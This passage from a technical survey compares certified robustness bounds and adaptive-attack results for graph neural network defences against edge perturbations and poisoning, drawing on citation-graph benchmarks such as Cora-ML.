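| PubMed | 2.7 s | 9.3 s | 2 hours |
| ogbn-arxiv | 40.9 s | 67.8 s | 15 hours |

The parts can train in parallel. But ST-GPA usually adds many more edges than this, and Gosch and colleagues could not scale the edge certificate to ogbn-arxiv.

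Nobody knows yet how loose the radii are. Gosch and colleagues added poisoned edges designed against a single GCN to the ensemble's graph, and they had almost no effect. A stronger test would use an attack that accounts for how the graph is split, but no such attack exists yet.

### Networks of infinite width

Voting does not use any details of how the network is trained. The alternative is to describe training exactly, which is possible when the network is infinitely wide. The network's behaviour then depends on the neural tangent kernel, a fixed function that measures how much a training step on one node changes the output at another. The trained network satisfies known conditions, which a mixed-integer program can include as constraints.

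*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* did this for changed node features, and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* extended it to flipped labels. Labels are easier because they do not enter the kernel, so the certificate can be exact. Changed features alter the kernel, so the method has to use bounds on the kernel's values.

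Gosch and colleagues compared the exact label certificate with ST-GPA's voting certificate on a version of Cora-ML with only two classes and a few dozen labels, a setting that favours the exact method. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 68.7% for the exact method and 66.5% for voting, but the voting result varied by 17.8 points between runs, so the two were about equal. With 10% flipped, certified accuracy was 32.6% for the exact method and 36.2% for voting. Voting could score higher than an exact method because the two certificates apply to different models.

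Mohgaonkar and colleagues (2026) have since scaled the exact label certificate to image datasets, with some loss of accuracy, but have not tried it on graphs. They also found that voting certificates for images understate robustness when there are few parts and are nearly exact when there are many.

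## How small the certified budgets are, and how they compare with heuristic defences under attack

Most certificates for a single node cover one or two added edges, or fewer than ten deleted ones. Papers on heuristic defences report good accuracy after an attack has changed hundreds of edges, but that accuracy reflects only the damage one attacker did, whereas a certificate limits the damage any attack within its budget could do. The two results can be compared only if they refer to the same model and the same attacker, which is rare in this literature.

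### Certified edge budgets side by side

*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) is the most useful source for a comparison. It certifies more than a dozen GNNs in one set-up, using randomized smoothing that deletes edges with probability 0.4 and adds them with probability 0.001. The paper's own model, Soft Medoid GDC, replaces the average over neighbours with one that ignores outliers.

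The table shows three of their models alongside results from earlier sections, all for Cora-ML. Only rows with the same letter can be compared, because they share an attacker, a data split and a measure.

| Group | Model | Source | Attacker | Certified result | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GCN, smoothed | Geisler and colleagues | adds or deletes edges anywhere | average radius 0.25 added, 5.37 deleted | 81.6% |
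| A | APPNP, smoothed | Geisler and colleagues | same | average radius 0.47 added, 5.53 deleted | 83.7% |
| A | Soft Medoid GDC, smoothed | Geisler and colleagues | same | average radius 0.89 added, 6.31 deleted | 77.5% |
| B | GCN, smoothed | Lai and colleagues | deletes 20 edges | 48.8% correct and certified | 78.1% |
| B | GCN on repaired graphs, smoothed | Lai and colleagues | same | 61.4% correct and certified | 79.3% |
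| C | GCN, smoothed | Lai and colleagues | adds 20 edges | 14.0% correct and certified | 14.0% |
| C | GCN on repaired graphs, smoothed | Lai and colleagues | same | 71.2% correct and certified | 75.0% |
| D | π-PPNP | Tao and colleagues | adds and deletes edges, with a limit per node but none overall | 13% certified | 83.7% |
| E | PGNNCert, 60 parts | Li and colleagues | changes 12 edges before training | 58.8% correct and certified | 68% |

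The average radius in group A covers only the papers the model classifies correctly. An average of 0.25 means most of these papers have no certificate against even one added edge.

Results on datasets with the same name may not be comparable either. Geisler and colleagues' version of Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, while Mujkanovic and colleagues' has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges. The share of labelled papers also varies. Geisler and colleagues trained on 20 papers per class, about 5% of the graph, while Gosch and colleagues used a much larger share for the MLP that reached 74% accuracy. None of the certified accuracies in the table reaches that figure, but a fair comparison would require training the MLP on each row's own split.

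The table omits two kinds of large budget. Collective certificates cover up to a thousand deletions, but the deletions are spread over the whole graph. Voting schemes have certified radii in the hundreds, but mostly for papers that they classify without any neighbours.

### Why the budgets are small

Many nodes are fragile. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked papers with between 1 and 25 neighbours, allowing up to twice as many changes as the target had neighbours. Almost every target was misclassified within that budget, and the number of changes needed was usually proportional to the number of neighbours. For the models they attacked, a paper with one neighbour therefore has a true radius of at most one, and a paper with four neighbours, about the average, has a true radius of at most seven. Better proof techniques could not raise these limits.

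Exact verifiers, whose results are not affected by loose bounds, also found that each of a fifth of the nodes in Cora has a single deletion that changes its label. For GCNs, Zügner and Günnemann found a single damaging edge for up to 11% of nodes.

The Soft Medoid shows why a node with few neighbours is hard to defend. In an ordinary GNN layer, one extreme neighbour can drag the average as far as it likes. Geisler and colleagues instead give each incoming vector $x_i$ a weight proportional to

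$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert\right),$$

so a vector far from all the others counts for almost nothing. The temperature $T$ controls how strict this is. At a very high temperature the result is the ordinary mean, and as $T$ approaches zero it becomes the medoid, the single most central vector.

Take a paper with two neighbours, and suppose that its own value and theirs are 1, 1.2 and 0.8. An attacker adds edges to papers with the value −9. With $T = 1$, the two kinds of average are:

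| Edges added | Mean | Soft Medoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1.50 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −3.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −4.00 | −5.06 |

The Soft Medoid's output changes little while genuine papers outnumber the attacker's, but it fails completely once the numbers are equal. This is a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible for this type of estimator. An attacker would need twenty such edges to break this layer's output for a paper with twenty neighbours, but only two for a paper with two.

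The Soft Medoid has few vectors to combine when a paper has few neighbours, so Geisler and colleagues first spread each paper's connections over the graph with personalized PageRank and keep the 64 strongest. For such papers, certified robustness was then up to eight times that of a GCN.

A high breakdown point limits how far an average can move, but it isn't a certificate, because a small movement may be enough to change a label. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), which introduced a related defence called the Soft Median, warns that even the best possible breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness and that the defence can give a false sense of robustness.

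Models are harder to defend when an attacker can add any edge, because there are far more edges to add than to delete. For every model Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, the strongest attacks they found consisted mostly of additions. In group A, the certified radius for deletions is about twenty times the radius for additions with a GCN, and seven times with the Soft Medoid.

The noise also limits the certified budgets. The flip rates in group A lower the GCN's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but with 10,000 noisy copies at 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote at these rates certifies at most eight deletions or two additions. Averages of five or six deletions are therefore close to the maximum, and this limit hides differences between the models. Higher rates would raise the limit, but group C shows the effect on a plain GCN when the noise adds enough edges to certify twenty changes.

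The last cause is loose bounds. A smoothing certificate has to hold for the worst classifier that fits the votes. Bojchevski and colleagues note that it therefore makes no use of the fact that a GNN may respond smoothly to small changes, or that neighbouring nodes often have the same label. A proof that used either fact might certify larger budgets, but how much larger is unknown because nobody has computed exact radii for a smoothed GNN on a graph of this size.

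I think ordinary GNNs have small certified radii mainly because the models are fragile, since the radii stay small even when the bounds are exact. The cause is harder to tell for smoothed models, because the noise limits the radius before the model's own weaknesses do.

### A floor and a ceiling for one model

A fair comparison of certified accuracy with accuracy under attack uses the same model, test nodes and threat model. Certified accuracy is then a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under the strongest known attack is an upper bound.

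Suppose a smoothed GCN classifies 200 papers, and an attacker may delete any two edges, choosing a different pair for each paper.

| | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| correct without an attack | 160 | 80% |
| still correct under the strongest known attack | 138 | 69% |
| correct and certified | 104 | 52% |

The worst-case accuracy is between 52% and 69%. Of the correct predictions, the certificate proves 104 robust and the attack proves 22 vulnerable. A better attack or a tighter proof could settle the other 34.

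Suppose an MLP trained on the same labels has an accuracy of 65%. The GCN has a weaker guarantee than the MLP, but it may still be more accurate under attack, since the strongest attack found so far only lowers its accuracy to 69%. If a new attack lowered it to 60%, the MLP would be the better choice against this attacker.

Now suppose someone attacks the base classifier instead and finds that only 100 papers, or 50%, remain correct. This is below the certified floor of 52% but doesn't contradict it, because the certificate covers the smoothed model, which takes a majority vote over noisy graphs. The attack was on the single GCN that supplies the votes, which is a different model even if it has the same accuracy on the clean graph.

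Many comparisons in the literature have this flaw. To attack the smoothed model properly, the attacker must run the GNN thousands of times for each graph considered to determine the result of the vote, while attacking the base classifier takes only one run per graph.

The attack and the certificate may also have different budgets. If an attack makes two deletions across all 200 papers, the resulting accuracy is still a valid upper bound on certified accuracy, but a very loose one, because two deletions can't affect most of the papers. An attack that makes 250 changes gives no upper bound for a certificate that covers two.

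Some researchers have computed both bounds for the same model, and the gap was often moderate. The convex relaxations for changed words and for whole-graph classification left only a minority of cases undecided, and the exact verifier Roblight decided almost every node in Cora. These results are mostly for small models or restricted attackers. The gap is much wider for large GNNs when attackers can add any edge.

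### Seven defences under adaptive attack

If a defence has no certificate, attacking it gives only an upper bound on its robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none of the designers had tried an attack adapted to their defence. The usual test was to attack an undefended GCN and then run the defended model on the altered graph.

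They sorted the defences by strategy and chose seven, usually the most cited of each type, before running any experiments. For each one they wrote a new attack with full knowledge of the model:

| Defence | How it is supposed to help | How the attack got around it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | removes edges between papers with too few words in common | considers only edges that pass the filter |
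| SVD-GCN | keeps only the main patterns of the adjacency matrix | picks edges that fit those patterns |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaner graph during training | optimizes against several trained models, so that success doesn't depend on one random start |
| GNNGuard | reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes | links similar nodes and deletes more edges |
| RGCN | gives less weight to uncertain features | follows the gradient directly, with no special tricks |
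| GRAND | trains on randomly altered features | fixes the random choices and starts from a strong attack on ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the mean with a soft median | lets the gradient reach possible neighbours as well as current ones |

Most of the attacks on the whole test set use projected gradient descent. The attacker treats edges as if they could be partly present and gives each pair of nodes a probability of being flipped. He repeatedly adjusts these probabilities in the direction that hurts the model most, and scales them back whenever the expected number of flips exceeds the budget. He then draws 100 random graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one that obeys the budget. For poisoning, a new variant called Meta-PGD also tracks how each change affects the model through its training.

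The attacker's objective also matters. An attacker who maximizes the ordinary training loss may waste changes on papers that the model already misclassifies. Mujkanovic and colleagues used objectives based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and one of these increases only slightly when a wrong prediction is pushed further.

For single targets, a simple greedy search was usually the strongest attack. It tries each possible flip at the target and its neighbours, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats.

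SVD-GCN took about three days to break. It replaces the adjacency matrix by an approximation built from the 50 most important eigenvectors $v_k$, which filters out most of the edges that older attacks add. The gradient through this step is unstable, so the attack estimates how much of each change would survive. With $P = \sum_k v_k v_k^\top$, it gives a flip between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

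and looks for damaging flips with high weights. These tend to connect nodes that already have many edges. In attacks on the whole test set, the budget was 2.5% of the edges (127) before training or 5% (253) after it. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% in one of these settings and 9% in the other. Random guessing among seven classes would get about 14%.

No other defence collapsed like this, but all of them were less robust than their designers had reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured each defence by the area under its curve of accuracy against attack budget, counting only the part above an MLP's accuracy for attacks on the whole test set. Replacing the transferred attacks with adaptive ones reduced this area by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the rest were about equal to it. GRAND and the soft-median defence kept an advantage in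 some settings.

The comparison may even overstate the defences' robustness relative to the GCN's. Many researchers have spent years attacking GCNs, while each defence faced one team's new attack, so the upper bound on robustness is probably tighter for the GCN than for the defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues also retuned most of the defences to make them as robust as possible, which almost always improved them.

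A standard set of attacked graphs does not remove the need for custom attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues published such a set as a first test, but they point out that SVD-GCN would have partly passed it if the set had not included the attack written for that model. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model did more damage than any attack borrowed from another model.

Foth and colleagues (2025) wrote adaptive attacks for graph transformers, a newer architecture whose attention and position encodings make gradients hard to compute, and found that these models can also be extremely fragile. On the ogbn-arxiv graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a version of the Jaccard filter for continuous features. It helped against a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a plain GCN against an adaptive one.

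Their study leaves out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would require a lot of computation. In 2023, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works well against changed edges once flaws in the earlier experiments are corrected. They tested it with adaptive attacks and also reported smoothing certificates, so their evidence is stronger than the usual test with an attack that wasn't designed for the defence. The certificates apply only to the smoothed versions of their models.

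### Certified radii beside attacked accuracy

Geisler and colleagues also report both measures, and their study includes three defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues later broke. The attacked accuracies in the table are for the base classifiers after an attack changed about 2,000 edges, a quarter of those in Cora-ML. The radii are for the smoothed versions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack after training | Attack before training | Radius, added edges | Radius, deleted edges |
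|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3% | 61.9% | 38.3% | 0.25 | 5.37 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 77.7% | 62.6% | 41.5% | 0.02 | 5.43 |
| SVD-GCN | 77.2% | 64.1% | 49.6% | 0.11 | 3.14 |
| RGCN | 79.6% | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.15 | 5.03 |
| Soft Medoid GDC | 76.8% | 71.9% | 47.4% | 0.89 | 6.31 |

The attack after training is projected gradient descent, and the one before training is Metattack. Geisler and colleagues computed the projected gradient descent attack on a separate GCN and gave every model the same altered graph, so this attack was not adaptive.

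In these tests, SVD-GCN had the highest accuracy under Metattack. Nettack, an older attack on single nodes, failed on 64% of its targets against SVD-GCN, compared with 18% against the GCN. But SVD-GCN's certified radii were less than half the GCN's for added edges and about 40% smaller for deleted ones. Adaptive attacks later showed that these low certificates were a better guide to its robustness than the earlier test results.

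A low certificate alone doesn't prove that a model is fragile, and the smoothed SVD-GCN is not the model that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked. But smoothing tests a model on thousands of random graphs, so tuning a defence to one attack doesn't help it here. All three of the older defences had smaller certified radii for added edges than the plain GCN, and Jaccard-GCN, which is designed to remove suspicious added edges, had the smallest.

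The Soft Medoid did well on both measures, and the later soft-median defence was one of the few that kept some of its advantage under adaptive attack. I take this as modest evidence that certified radii can be used to rank defences even when they are too small to offer practical protection. The evidence comes from a handful of models on two citation graphs, so the comparison is worth repeating on newer defences.

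The Soft Medoid's robustness came with clean accuracy about five points below the GCN's and only about half the GCN's certified robustness to changed words. A higher temperature reduces both drawbacks. At $T = 1$, accuracy is within half a point of the GCN's, and the average radius for added edges is 0.66. So a GNN can become noticeably more robust with almost no loss of accuracy, though a radius of 0.66 edges is still very small.

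Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise found no general conflict between accuracy and robustness to edge changes. In their tests, the defences with high clean accuracy also tended to be more robust.

More recent work improves the node features instead of the graph. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) replaced simple word counts with vectors from language models. They combined eight ways of producing these vectors with three GNNs and tested the 24 models under six attacks on the edges and three on the text. One of their four datasets appeared after many of the language models, so those models had probably not seen the answers in training. The models with richer features were more accurate under attack than a baseline with simple features and lost a smaller share of their accuracy, especially when the attacks were strong.

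This is plausible, since a GNN that gets more information from the abstract depends less on the citations. But the attacker in these tests has access to the data and not the model, so the attacks are not adaptive, and the results for the seven older defences are a reason for caution. Ma and colleagues measure accuracy under attack and its relative drop, which give an upper bound on each model's robustness but no lower bound.

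An MLP can also use better features, so the GNN has a stronger baseline to beat. Ma and colleagues also tested a defence that uses the language-model vectors to clean the poisoned graph, and in some cases the cleaned graph gave higher accuracy than the original one. Perhaps much of the useful structure in those cases comes from the text, as with the repaired graphs in *AuditVotes*.

### Using certified radii to choose targets

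Certificates can also help attackers choose which nodes to target. An attacker with a fixed budget can cause more errors by avoiding nodes that need many changes. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) compute a certified radius for each node by randomized smoothing and give nodes with small radii more weight in the attack's objective. Any existing attack that maximizes such an objective can use these weights.

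For poisoning, the attacker trains a separate GNN on each of many noisy graphs and combines their votes, which gives a radius against changes made before training. He can reuse the same models for every node. Wang and colleagues report that the weights substantially improved existing attacks before and after training.

The certificates remain valid under these attacks. The attacker uses the radii as a rough ranking, which can be useful even if each radius is far below the true radius. A defender could also use the ranking, for example to decide which accounts a person should check by hand. Keeping the radii secret would offer little protection, since an attacker who knows the graph can train a GNN and compute similar radii.

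### Is the number of edges the right measure?

A budget of three edges treats all nodes and all edges alike. Researchers have repeatedly objected that three new edges may be enough to change a node's true class, and that some edges are much harder to forge than others.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* makes the first objection with synthetic graphs, and simple arithmetic illustrates it. Suppose two subjects are equally common, a paper is four times as likely to cite a given paper in its own subject as one in the other, and missing citations are not evidence for either subject. If a paper's only citation is to a physics paper and its abstract is uninformative, the odds are 4 to 1 that it belongs to physics. After two new citations to biology papers, the odds are 4 to 1 for biology. An ideal classifier should change its answer, so a certificate for two added edges would prove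 that the model ignores good evidence.

The right radius depends on the paper. If a paper has ten physics citations, it takes eleven biology citations to make biology the more likely subject. If it has only one citation but its words make physics a hundred times as likely as biology, it takes five biology citations.

Forged citations don't change a paper's subject, so the model should keep its prediction when they are added. But it receives the same graph whether the links are forged or genuine, so a model that ignores two forged links would also ignore them if they were genuine. Whether it is worse to be misled by forged links or to ignore genuine ones depends on how common forgeries are, which a count of edges doesn't measure.

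Another reply is to tie the budget to the number of neighbours. Bojchevski and Günnemann allow no changes to the outgoing edges of nodes that have few outgoing edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the budget for single targets to the number of neighbours, so that attacks are equally serious for papers with few or many neighbours. But their largest budget is twice the number of neighbours, and in the example above, half that budget would usually be enough to make the true subject doubtful. Some of the label changes they count as failures might therefore be reasonable if the new edges were genuine. This doesn't excuse the defences' results, because the plain GCN was attacked with the same budgets.

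Some earlier work required an attack to leave the distribution of node degrees almost unchanged, so that nobody would notice the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped this rule. They argue that the degree distribution is only one arbitrary property of a graph, that it has no clear connection to any node's class, and that attackers can satisfy the rule with hardly any loss of strength.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* found that combining a GNN with label propagation, which uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, made the GNN less likely to ignore real changes without making it easier to attack.

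These arguments make the small budgets look somewhat less disappointing. If citations are real evidence of a paper's subject, a radius of one or two may be as much as we should want for a paper with three neighbours, but it is far too little for one with twenty. A smoothing certificate does not account for this difference because it depends only on the votes.

The second objection, that some edge changes are harder to make than others, can be answered more directly by giving additions and deletions different weights in the budget. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, weighting additions more heavily raised certified accuracy without any change to the model. The weights have to come from knowledge of the application. For example, a spammer can easily link his page to a newspaper but may be unable to get the newspaper to link back.
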